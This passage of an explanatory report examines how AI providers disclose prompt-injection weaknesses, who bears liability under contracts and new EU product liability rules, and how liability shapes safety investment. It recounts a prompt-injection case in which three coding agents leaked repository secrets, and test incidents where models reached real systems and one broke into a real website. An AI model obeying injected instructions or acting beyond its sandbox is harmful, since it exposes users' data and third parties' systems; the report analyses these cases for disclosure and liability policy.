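Not every project was exposed. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets when a proposed change comes from an outsider's copy of the project, but many agent set-ups use a different trigger that provides them.

Guan told Anthropic first, in October 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that in November Anthropic paid him $100, raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 (critical), and updated the tool's documentation. Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan sent more evidence, and paid him $500 in March (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential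 Theft*).

Guan published his findings on 15 April, about six months after the first report. None of the three companies had issued a public advisory or a CVE identifier by then, and VentureBeat still found none several days later. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes Guan as saying he knew that some users were pinned to a vulnerable version and might never learn of it. Developers who pin versions to avoid unannounced changes also miss unannounced fixes.

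Anthropic's documentation did warn that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and was suitable only for reviewing trusted contributions. It also recommended a GitHub setting that makes a project member approve outsiders' contributions before the agent runs. According to VentureBeat, users who let the agent read untrusted contributions accepted the extra risk and were responsible for restricting what it could do. The design advice is hard to fault, but it was poor notice of a critical flaw, because a team that had already installed the tool would have had to reread the documentation to find it.

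VentureBeat's headline says that one vendor's system card predicted the leak. It means the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which VentureBeat says carried the same warning. Anthropic published that card months after Guan's report, so it already knew about the weakness it was disclosing. Even so, Anthropic told its users more than VentureBeat could find in Google's or OpenAI's cards.

A CVE identifier would have suited this flaw because it lay in the software around the model. Anthropic could have objected that the CVE rules exclude risks that arise when a user departs from the default settings in a well-documented way. But the rules also favour disclosure when people other than the supplier need to act, and Anthropic had asked users in its warning to change a setting.

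An advisory that declared the problem fixed would have misled people, though. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had added protective instructions to the prompt and Anthropic had blocked one command. He thought the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle, but he had not attempted a full bypass. GitHub described its problem as an architectural limitation. GitHub's plans included a firewall for outgoing traffic and tighter limits on which secrets each process can reach, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

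Companies issued more identifiers over the following months. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned CVE-2026-54316 to flaws in Claude Code by August. Practice still varied between companies. When the security company Wiz reported one flaw to the makers of six coding assistants, Amazon and Cursor each issued a CVE and a fix, and Google fixed its product. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Anthropic rejected the report on the grounds that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Current versions of Claude Code handle the case differently. A scanner that relied on CVE numbers would have alerted Amazon's and Cursor's customers to this flaw, but not Anthropic's.

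All these identifiers belong to agent software. If Guan had found only that a model obeys a certain kind of hidden text unusually often, there would have been no obvious product version to assign an identifier to.

### When the test was wrong

A customer may also need to hear that an old test result is unreliable. In summer 2026 Anthropic went back over its past cybersecurity tests, more than 141,000 runs in all. It identified three incidents where a model working in a third party's test environment had reached real systems. OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in an environment from the testing company Irregular. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did. The made-up name of its target matched a real website, and the model broke into that site.

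Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario, fixed it and notified the affected parties, according to a commentary in SC Media. Two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything until it told them.

These tests measured how well models can attack other systems. A comparable fault in a prompt-injection test could distort a figure that the mailbox firm relies on. For example, if the sending tool in a simulated mailbox were broken, no attack could get data out, and the model would appear to resist every attack. The evaluator might notice the fault months later, after the provider had published the result and customers had relied on it to choose the model.

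Testing contracts usually require the evaluator to report problems found in the client's own engagement. The SC Media columnist proposes that an evaluator that finds a material defect in a test environment should also have to tell every client whose tests used that environment, even if it found the defect during someone else's test. The client could also ask which of its past runs used the faulty configuration. To answer, the evaluator would need a dated record of every run, including the environment's version and network access, the targets, and the model and safeguards under test.

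Keeping such records costs something, but far less than reconstructing them after the logs have expired, and the duty covers only defects that could have affected the client. But the evaluator's client is the provider, so the mailbox firm would hear of the defect only if the provider passed the news on. A provider could promise to do so at little expense, since it would only need to add a dated correction to the system card and email the developers who use the model. A firm that hires its own tester can put the columnist's clause in the contract.

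### Shared reports, and what they tell attackers

The most developed proposal for spreading news of flaws is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues. Two of its co-authors work for HackerOne, which runs bug bounty schemes for Anthropic and others. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets describe a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a central hub to collect reports and share them across organisations. They want disclosure to be the default, as it is in many schemes for ordinary software.

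HackerOne would plausibly gain business from a hub, but the case for one is good regardless. Guan tested products one after another and found that three companies had the same problem. A hub could have sent his first report to every company with a similar agent. A standard form could also include details that a CVE record leaves out, such as how many attempts the finder made, how many succeeded, and which model snapshot and safeguards were tested.

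The main objection to wide notice is that it tells attackers about a weakness before anyone can fix it. A fix can also help attackers. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who reported a series of flaws in Anthropic's coding tools, said each patch showed him where to look next. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) quotes him as saying that the attacks became harder to detect with each round. He also criticised paying for one bypass at a time, because it lets a company treat a flaw as closed while the underlying exposure remains.

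In another case from 2026, the security company AIR found a flaw that let attackers replace an add-on in four coding agents, even if the user had pinned a reviewed version. AIR told the vendors in June. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had patched their agents, Microsoft had not, and Google had retired its product instead of repairing it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). Publication gave attackers a flaw that still worked against two of the products, but it also gave those products' users a reason to remove their add-ons or switch to another agent. Waiting longer would not have protected Google's users, since no patch was coming.

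That difficulty is worse for models, because a complete fix may never come, and an embargo that lasts until then could last as long as the model does. Any embargo therefore needs an end date that applies even if the provider hasn't fixed the weakness.

Before that date, the case for telling customers depends mostly on whether they can do anything about the weakness. The mailbox firm could stop its assistant from opening spreadsheets within minutes, and attackers would learn little from a notice advising this that they couldn't easily find out anyway. If customers can't take a precaution like this, the provider would probably do more good by staying silent for a few weeks while it trains a classifier. But if attackers are already using the weakness, staying silent mainly keeps the victims from finding out.

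For now, the firm can't count on the provider to notify it of a weakness. VentureBeat advises companies to check with each vendor's security contact every 48 hours, which is realistic for a bank's security team but hardly for a firm with one engineer. That engineer can still subscribe to the provider's changelog and to advisories for any agent software the firm uses. The firm should also decide in advance who may switch off attachments, or the whole assistant, without waiting for a meeting. If the firm learns of a weakness too late, the remaining question is whether a provider that knew about it has to pay for any of the damage.

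## Who pays when a rented model fails

If the assistant leaks data, the firm's claim against the provider depends first on the contract the firm accepted when it opened its API account. Small customers usually get the provider's standard terms, under which the provider owes little even if its model was unusually easy to hijack. The people whose data leaked never agreed to those terms, so their claims depend on the law rather than the contract.

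### What the standard contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to contracts, lists a version effective from 17 June 2025. The OpenAI clauses below come from its Services Agreement of May 2025. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so customers should check each clause against it. For Google, the table combines Google Cloud's service-specific terms with automated summaries of its main terms by ConductAtlas, the latest dated October 2026.

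| | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty on the service | It matches its documentation in all material respects | None | None, as far as the law allows |
| Who judges whether the results are suitable | Customer | Customer, including whether a person should review them | Customer, for agents |
| Most the provider pays | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, with one exception | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
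| Lawsuits the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Lawsuits the customer covers | Over its application, content or misuse | Over its inputs, data or misuse | Over its application, data or misuse |
| Changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | New terms after 30 days' notice | 12 months' notice before ending a service |

OpenAI's warranty is the only one of the three that concerns how the service works. A customer could rely on it if the API lacked a safeguard described in the documentation. It would probably not help after a prompt injection attack, because a system card reports test results, which are hardly a guarantee that a particular customer's mailbox is safe.

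An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages when a third party sues. All three providers offer one for claims that their service infringes intellectual property, but none extends it to security failures. A firm is therefore better protected if its assistant copies a page of someone's novel than if it emails out clients' files. This cover also has conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, API customers lose it if they ignored or did not use relevant safety features.

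The indemnity that the customer gives the provider is easier to overlook. If a client sued OpenAI over the leak, the firm would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, because the claim relates to the firm's application. The cap of 12 months' payments does not apply to indemnities, so the firm's liability is unlimited, while OpenAI's is usually capped. Anthropic's equivalent clause covers claims related to the customer's inputs and data, which plausibly include both the malicious email and the leaked files. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises from its own wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.

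The caps are low for small customers. A firm that spends €300 a month on a model could recover at most €3,600, whatever it lost. Anthropic and OpenAI also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and Anthropic's list expressly includes lost data. OpenAI lifts that exclusion if it breaches its own security measures or its duty of confidentiality, but the 12-month cap still applies. Only gross negligence or wilful misconduct removes both the exclusion and the cap.

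Anthropic makes no such exception, but California law, which governs its contracts outside Europe, provides a partial one. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. That rule might apply to a provider that deliberately deceived customers about a test, but it would not apply to one that merely tested too little.

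Providers have added stricter clauses for agents. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its Dots do and share on their behalf, and for supervising them in a way that suits the possible consequences. Google makes customers "solely responsible" for the actions of agents built with its agent services, and for deciding what data those agents can reach. It also excludes an agent's actions from "Generated Output", the category its copyright indemnity covers. An assistant that the firm runs on its own server and connects to a plain model API may fall outside these clauses, but the general terms lead to much the same result.

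A firm that rents a model through a host can have even less recourse. Google disclaims all liability for models it offers under another company's terms, so a customer who uses such a model through Google's cloud has to seek any remedy from the other company.

None of the clauses on changes clearly requires the provider to warn customers when a model becomes easier to hijack but otherwise works as before. OpenAI's customers may cancel if an update materially weakens the service's security features taken as a whole. They have to give notice within five business days of the update, so a customer who learns of the change after that has missed the deadline.

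OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration. An arbitrator's decision does not bind later cases and often stays confidential, so customers may wait a long time to learn how these clauses apply to prompt injection.

### What the new European rules add

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

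Software now counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Under the German draft, the maker of a component can also be liable if it agreed to the integration and the component caused the damage, according to Kociok's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026). A component may be a connected digital service, and a rented model seems to fit because the assistant cannot work without it. The maker's consent should be easy to show, because Anthropic and OpenAI both expressly permit customers to build the model into their own products.

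Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. The new EU directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided the manufacturer still has control. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a manufacturer that can still supply updates generally keeps control. The provider of a closed model runs every copy or authorises the host that does, so it would struggle to argue that it had lost control. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either.

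The starting date is less clear for models. Many assistants launched in 2027 will run on models released in 2026, and courts will have to decide which rules apply to the older component. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring an earlier product under the new rules. Retraining a model could plausibly qualify, but a small adjustment to a classifier probably would not.

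#### Evidence that a court can order

A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists testing materials and monitoring data as possible evidence, along with documents that the defendant must create from information it already has. A provider could therefore have to hand over the attack success rates that it declined to give its customers. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but if the defendant disobeys it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

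Presumptions also help claimants prove their case. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, a product is presumed defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. Mondaq's *Defective by design* adds that someone harmed by an AI system does not have to explain how it works to show that difficulty. The defendant can rebut each presumption, so a provider with good test results would have a strong reason to produce them.

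German legislators went further and let courts order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that a third party may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and that its refusal does not create a presumption of defect. If someone sued only the mailbox firm, the provider could withhold its results more easily than if it were a defendant.

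This part of the German law may not survive a legal challenge. The directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, and at a parliamentary hearing in April the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany had the power to add such a rule. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) also records that a consumer representative wanted access to evidence before a lawsuit. Wagner saw little need for this, because a defendant that expects a disclosure order has reason to show its evidence early and deter a hopeless claim.

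#### Who cannot use these rules

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the mailbox firm cannot use it to recover its own losses from the provider. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used professionally.

A leak copies data without destroying it. The directive's recitals add that a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss should not by itself create liability. A customer could claim under the directive if a hijacked assistant deleted the only copy of their family photographs, but would have to rely on other law if it sent the photographs to a stranger. The EU had planned a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*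 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes the withdrawal as leaving liability largely to national law.

National governments have been slow to adopt the new rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve other member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland, where Anthropic's European contracting company is based, had not published a draft by early December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

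Delay matters because a directive generally binds governments, and a private person cannot enforce it directly against a company until national law adopts it. Courts should read existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The rules will also differ between countries that have adopted the directive. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for presuming a defect, which Reed Smith suspects may conflict with the directive.

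In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software in October 2026. Its consultation runs until January 2027, and the Commission does not expect to publish a final report before late 2027.

### What North American cases have settled

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a traveller could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

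The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an attack. The mailbox firm would still find its reasoning hard to avoid, because a client sees only the firm's assistant and has no reason to know whose model it runs on. Moffatt did not have to identify the chatbot's supplier, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether Air Canada could recover anything from that supplier.

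*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a software vendor, and not only the company using its software, can face a claim. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant-screening tools discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated. The agency theory depends on discrimination statutes and on employers having delegated part of a hiring decision, so it offers little help to the victim of a data leak. Workday's position is also closer to the downstream developer's than to the model provider's.

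The closest American ruling on model makers as component suppliers is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss claims that the app was a defective product and that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The complaint alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its language model into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on either claim. A provider that sells API access to a firm it has never dealt with takes a much smaller part in the integration. American product liability law, like the EU directive, also generally leaves purely financial losses to contracts.

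Regulators can act even when no injured party has brought a claim. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations. The agency was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include a misleading claim about a model's security. But subpoenas do not establish a violation, and customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute themselves. The mailbox firm would benefit mainly if the investigation made test results public.

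### A leak of client files

Suppose the firm lets its assistant search its clients' files as well as supplier invoices. A stranger's email contains hidden text that causes the assistant to send the files of 200 clients to an outside address. The firm spends €90,000 on investigators, lawyers, notices and compensation.

The clients will turn to the firm first, because it promised to keep their files confidential and chose to give the assistant access to them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm is normally the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. It may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and individual clients can claim compensation if inadequate security harmed them.

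Those individuals might also claim against the provider, which usually handles the data as the firm's "processor". As a processor, it is liable if it breaches its own duties under the GDPR, including the duty to keep data appropriately secure, or acts against the firm's lawful instructions. A client could argue that the provider acted against those instructions when its model followed a stranger's. The argument is untested, and the provider would reply that it returned the model's output only to the firm, whose own software sent the email. If the client won, the provider might try to recover the money from the firm under the indemnity, unless the provider's own violation of the law prevented this.

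The contract would weaken the firm's claim against the provider. It does not warrant that the model resists injection, the provider's indemnity does not cover leaks, and much of the €90,000 may count as indirect loss. With an API bill of €300 a month, the firm could recover at most €3,600 under the ordinary cap, or 4% of the cost. A lawyer would probably charge more than that to bring the claim. To get past the cap in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the firm would have to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, for instance by showing that the provider knew of a severe weakness, could easily have warned customers and chose not to.

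#### How missing test results affect each claim

A client who sues the firm can prove much of the case without the provider's evaluations. The leaked files and the log of outgoing emails show what happened. Under the GDPR, the firm must prove that its security was appropriate, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency (*Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*). The court also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate.

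The firm therefore has to defend choosing a model whose resistance it could not fully assess. Its own tests, its narrow permissions and a dated copy of the system card would all help. Its questions to the provider also show care, but they could hurt its defense if the provider never answered and the firm connected the client files anyway, because the client's lawyer will say that the firm knowingly accepted an unknown risk.

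The firm would have to prove its claim against the provider, and it lacks the evidence. A single successful attack does not show that a model is worse than it should be, because even the most resistant model on the market would fail somewhere among thousands of customers. The firm would need the attack success rate for the model snapshot and safeguards it used, and comparable rates for other models. It would also want to know whether the provider's red team had found the same attack before launch. An arbitrator can order the provider to disclose this information, but few firms will pay to seek that order to recover €3,600.

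Secrecy can also weaken the provider's case. A provider that withheld a 30% attack success rate cannot easily argue that the customer understood the risk. It has a better case if it cites a general warning about prompt injection and the clause that makes the customer decide when a person should review outputs. Those are good arguments against a firm that let its assistant send client files without any check, but they are weaker if the firm relied on a specific false statement, such as a written confirmation that a certain classifier covered API requests.

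The new product liability rules change this balance only for people whose damage qualifies. The customer whose family photographs the assistant deleted could sue the provider as a component maker and ask the court to make it disclose its test results. The directive gives no such right to the firm that built the assistant, although that firm has the most use for the results.

### What insurance pays for

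The firm can recover so little from the provider that its survival after the leak may depend on its own insurance. A cyber policy typically pays for investigators, notices to clients, legal defence and some compensation. Professional liability insurance may cover claims that the firm served its clients badly. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, and many exclude data breaches.

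The policy's wording matters because an insurer could dispute whether cover for "unauthorised access" applies when the assistant had permission to read the files and send email. The firm should also check whether the policy covers liability assumed by contract, which many policies exclude. Without that cover, the firm would itself have to pay any indemnity it owed the provider.

Some insurers are explicitly excluding AI from their policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, and a firm may still find cover in a cyber policy, but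 it cannot assume that its policy wording will stay the same at renewal.

European brokers have begun to warn clients too. AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), published eight days before the German law takes effect, urges them to check their existing policies for gaps. Reed Smith recommends reviewing product liability, cyber and technology policies together, including their exclusions and the countries they cover.

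Rented models are hard to insure because there are few past losses from which to price the risk, and insurers can see no more of the provider's evaluations than the firms they cover can. A weakness in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers can spread the cost of unrelated fires across many customers, but that works badly when all the customers depend on the same model.

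Specialist policies use tests in place of the missing data. In 2025 the company Armilla launched cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. This could help the mailbox firm after an unannounced change to the model, but it would help less if the model had been easy to hijack from the start and the assessment had missed that.

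### Should the party closest to the use pay?

There is a good case for leaving most of the loss with the firm. The firm decided that the assistant could read client files and write to strangers, and it could have prevented the worst outcome by withholding either permission. The provider never saw the application, and it charged a few cents for the request, too little to insure against a €90,000 leak. If providers had to cover such losses, they would raise their prices, and a customer who uses the model to sort recipes would help cover the losses of one who connects it to medical records. Providers might also refuse small customers whose designs they had no time to inspect.

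This argument is convincing about the size of the damage, which depends mostly on the permissions the firm grants. It is much less convincing about the probability of a successful attack, which the firm has no cheap way to measure. Making the firm responsible for judging the model does not give it the means to do so, and a small firm cannot negotiate for those means.

When the work is answering questions about invoices, a provider can fairly reply that the firm could have built a narrower assistant. For work that requires judgment, the same reply can amount to telling the firm not to offer the service.

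Dividing the risk according to what each party knows and controls would be fairer. The firm would be liable for the access it gave the assistant. The provider would be liable for making false statements about its tests, removing a promised safeguard without notice, or staying silent about a serious weakness that customers could have guarded against. The provider would not have to guarantee that every attack fails, so it could price this liability without inspecting each application.

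The standard contracts do not divide the risk this way, but a customer can ask for it. Anthropic's terms allow other amendments if both sides sign them. A bank that spends millions a year could seek a warranty that the published results apply to a named snapshot with named safeguards, and a higher liability cap if that proves untrue. The mailbox firm, which spends €300 a month, will probably have to accept the standard terms and avoid giving the assistant access to the client files.

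## How the division of responsibility changes who invests in safety

The standard contracts leave most of the loss from a hijacked assistant with the firm that built the assistant, while the provider holds the test results and is the only one who can retrain the model. This division also affects how much each spends on preventing attacks.

### A flaw that one company could fix

Suppose a model tends to obey instructions hidden in spreadsheets, and 1,000 firms have built assistants on it. The provider could train the tendency away for €200,000. If it doesn't, each firm can protect itself for €1,000 by keeping spreadsheets away from its assistant and having staff handle them. A firm that does nothing can expect to lose €1,500 to attacks over the life of the model.

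If 1,000 firms each spend €1,000 to protect themselves, they spend €1 million on a problem that the provider could have solved for €200,000. Each firm's decision is sensible, but the provider has no direct reason to act because it bears none of the losses. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the losses.

The firms could in principle pay for the repair themselves, which would cost them €200 each and save them €800. But a firm can't see whether the provider did the work, or how well, and a rival that hasn't repaired its model can make the same promise. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes this problem in the used car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer the price of an average car, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average gets worse. A model provider is more likely to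 stay in the market and spend its money on speed, price and ability instead, because customers can check those quickly.

In practice the firms may not know about the spreadsheets. If they don't, some will do nothing and lose the €1,500, while more cautious ones will pay to guard against weaknesses the model doesn't have.

Making the provider pay for everything would create the opposite moral hazard. A firm that expected full compensation for leaked client files would have less reason to restrict its assistant's access to them. Each side therefore needs some reason to take care.

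### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A government could instead require a minimum level of safety, but it has to decide whom the rule should bind. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study that choice with a game between a provider of general-purpose AI and a developer who adapts it. They reduce performance and safety to one number each, so "safety" stands for any kind of harm, not specifically for resistance to attack. The game runs as follows:

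1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the provider, the developer, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the future revenue.
3. The provider brings the technology from zero to some level of performance and safety, and pays for that work.
4. The developer improves it further and pays for the improvement.
5. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the final performance and safety.

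Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Let *x* be the safety level the provider reaches, *y* the final level, and *s* the provider's share of the revenue. With the simplest values for costs and revenue, the profits are:

provider's profit = *s·y* − *x*²

developer's profit = (1 − *s*)·*y* − (*y* − *x*)²

Because of the squared terms, each further step in safety costs more than the last. Without any rule, the provider contributes *s*/2 and the developer adds (1 − *s*)/2, so the product's safety level is always 0.5. If they split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875.

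A law requiring developers, but not providers, to reach 0.4 would lower the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the provider could stop working on safety altogether. A developer who received a model with no safety work would add only 0.25 if there were no law, but now it must reach 0.4 or give up the product. Reaching 0.4 costs the developer 0.16 and its half of the revenue is 0.2, so it carries on for a profit of 0.04. The provider earns 0.2 without investing in safety, slightly more than it earned before the law.

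That calculation holds the split at half. In the worked case that Laufer and colleagues give, the minimum is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit:

| Rule | Provider adds | Developer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Developer must reach 0.4, equal split | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
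| Developer must reach 0.49, new split | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and developer 1, equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the 0.49 case, safety falls by only 2%, but the provider's share of the revenue rises from 50% to almost 88% and the developer is left with nothing. Laufer and colleagues also prove that in the safety-only game, for any fixed split that gives both companies something, there is a minimum just below the unregulated level that makes the product less safe. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the provider takes a larger share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't make the product less safe.

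The last row of the table shows that when the rule binds both companies, safety can double and both can earn more. A voluntary agreement to do the same would not have held, because once the provider had done its part, the developer would have earned more by doing less than it promised. The rule makes that promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

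The pattern held in computer solutions to 49,686 versions of the game that again included performance. The harmful rules were again weak and aimed mainly at the developer, and the rules that benefited both companies applied about equally to each. In further simulations with a rule on the developer alone, the provider worked only on performance and left safety to the developer.

### A model in which the provider does not cut back

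*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a rule on downstream products never lowers the provider's investment in safety. In the paper's model, one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The provider invests in safety first. Each firm then negotiates its fee, adds its own safety work, and competes for customers. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

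Safety work here mostly means collecting training data, and each extra batch prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The provider's data helps every firm, though it suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data would. Each firm aims for a target level of safety and supplies whatever is missing:

firm's own work = target − provider's contribution, or zero if the provider has already reached the target

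The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing. A safer model saves the firms work, and the provider takes part of that saving through the fee. A rule that requires less safety than the firms already aim for changes nothing. A stricter rule gives the firms more work, which makes a safer model worth at least as much to them, so the provider invests as much as before or more. However, a very strict rule could lead firms to give up the model.

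According to Tsoy, the provider may still invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it receives only part of what its work is worth. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone, so they never do. The thousand firms with the spreadsheet problem would be in the same position even if nothing were secret. The provider also tends to invest less when it charges by the token, as most APIs do, than when it charges a subscription.

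### Which model is closer to the API market

The two results differ partly because the developers react differently to a provider that does less. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the developer does best by adding a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives. A provider that does less therefore ends up with a worse product and less revenue, unless a rule forces the developer to fill the gap. Tsoy's firms fill the gap even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. The reactions differ because Laufer and colleagues assume that each step in safety costs more than the last and brings in the same revenue, while Tsoy assumes that each step costs the same and brings a smaller benefit than the last.

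When the price is set also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the split before anyone does any work, so the developer can't respond to a poor AI model by paying a smaller share. In Tsoy's, the fee is set afterwards, and a less safe AI model earns a lower fee. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's stylised costs and its lack of an explicit model of competition and bargaining.

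Tsoy's order of events is closer to how APIs work. A provider trains a model and publishes a price, and then customers build on it. The mailbox firm pays for tokens, not a share of its assistant's earnings, but it doesn't negotiate the price; it pays the list price or goes elsewhere. It can reward a more secure model only if it can recognise one.

Both models assume that the developer knows exactly how safe the provider's model is before deciding what to add. Tsoy also assumes that a regulator can audit safety perfectly. The mailbox firm, by contrast, has a system card that covers browsers and coding tools, and it has no result for a mailbox.

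If the firms couldn't see how much the provider had invested in safety, Tsoy's reassuring result would probably not hold. The fee couldn't depend on that investment, so the provider would have little reason to do more than the minimum. The firms would expect this and do nearly all the work themselves, each investing separately in much the same protection. This is close to the outcome Laufer and colleagues warn about, but the cause would be secrecy rather than a badly placed rule. The sequence of events in Tsoy's model fits the API market better, but its conclusion about the provider best fits a market where customers can compare security results.

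Both models also leave out attackers. In Tsoy's model, accidents become steadily rarer as training data grows. But someone trying to hijack an assistant will look for weaknesses the training missed, so the same investment may provide less protection against attacks.

In Tsoy's model, moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider raises its fees to match. This seems to weaken the case for dividing liability, but the result again requires both sides to know the risk and to negotiate the fee and the firm's safety work together. When only the provider knows how often attacks succeed, making it bear some of the loss gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Liability added to what the firms already bear can raise investment even in Tsoy's model, if safety work can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it mainly reduces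 the profits that would have paid for the work.

For ordinary prompt injection, EU law currently resembles the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about. Developers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements for robustness and cybersecurity, while model providers' testing duties concern systemic risks. Laufer and colleagues' model is too simple to justify predicting that the rules will make products less safe, but it supports adding a requirement for providers, such as a minimum standard of injection testing with published results.

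### How responsibility moves along the chain

Both models assume that companies work out what safety is worth to them. Interviews with engineers suggest that many never make this calculation, because they think safety is someone else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm, but they almost always thought another team or company should deal with it.

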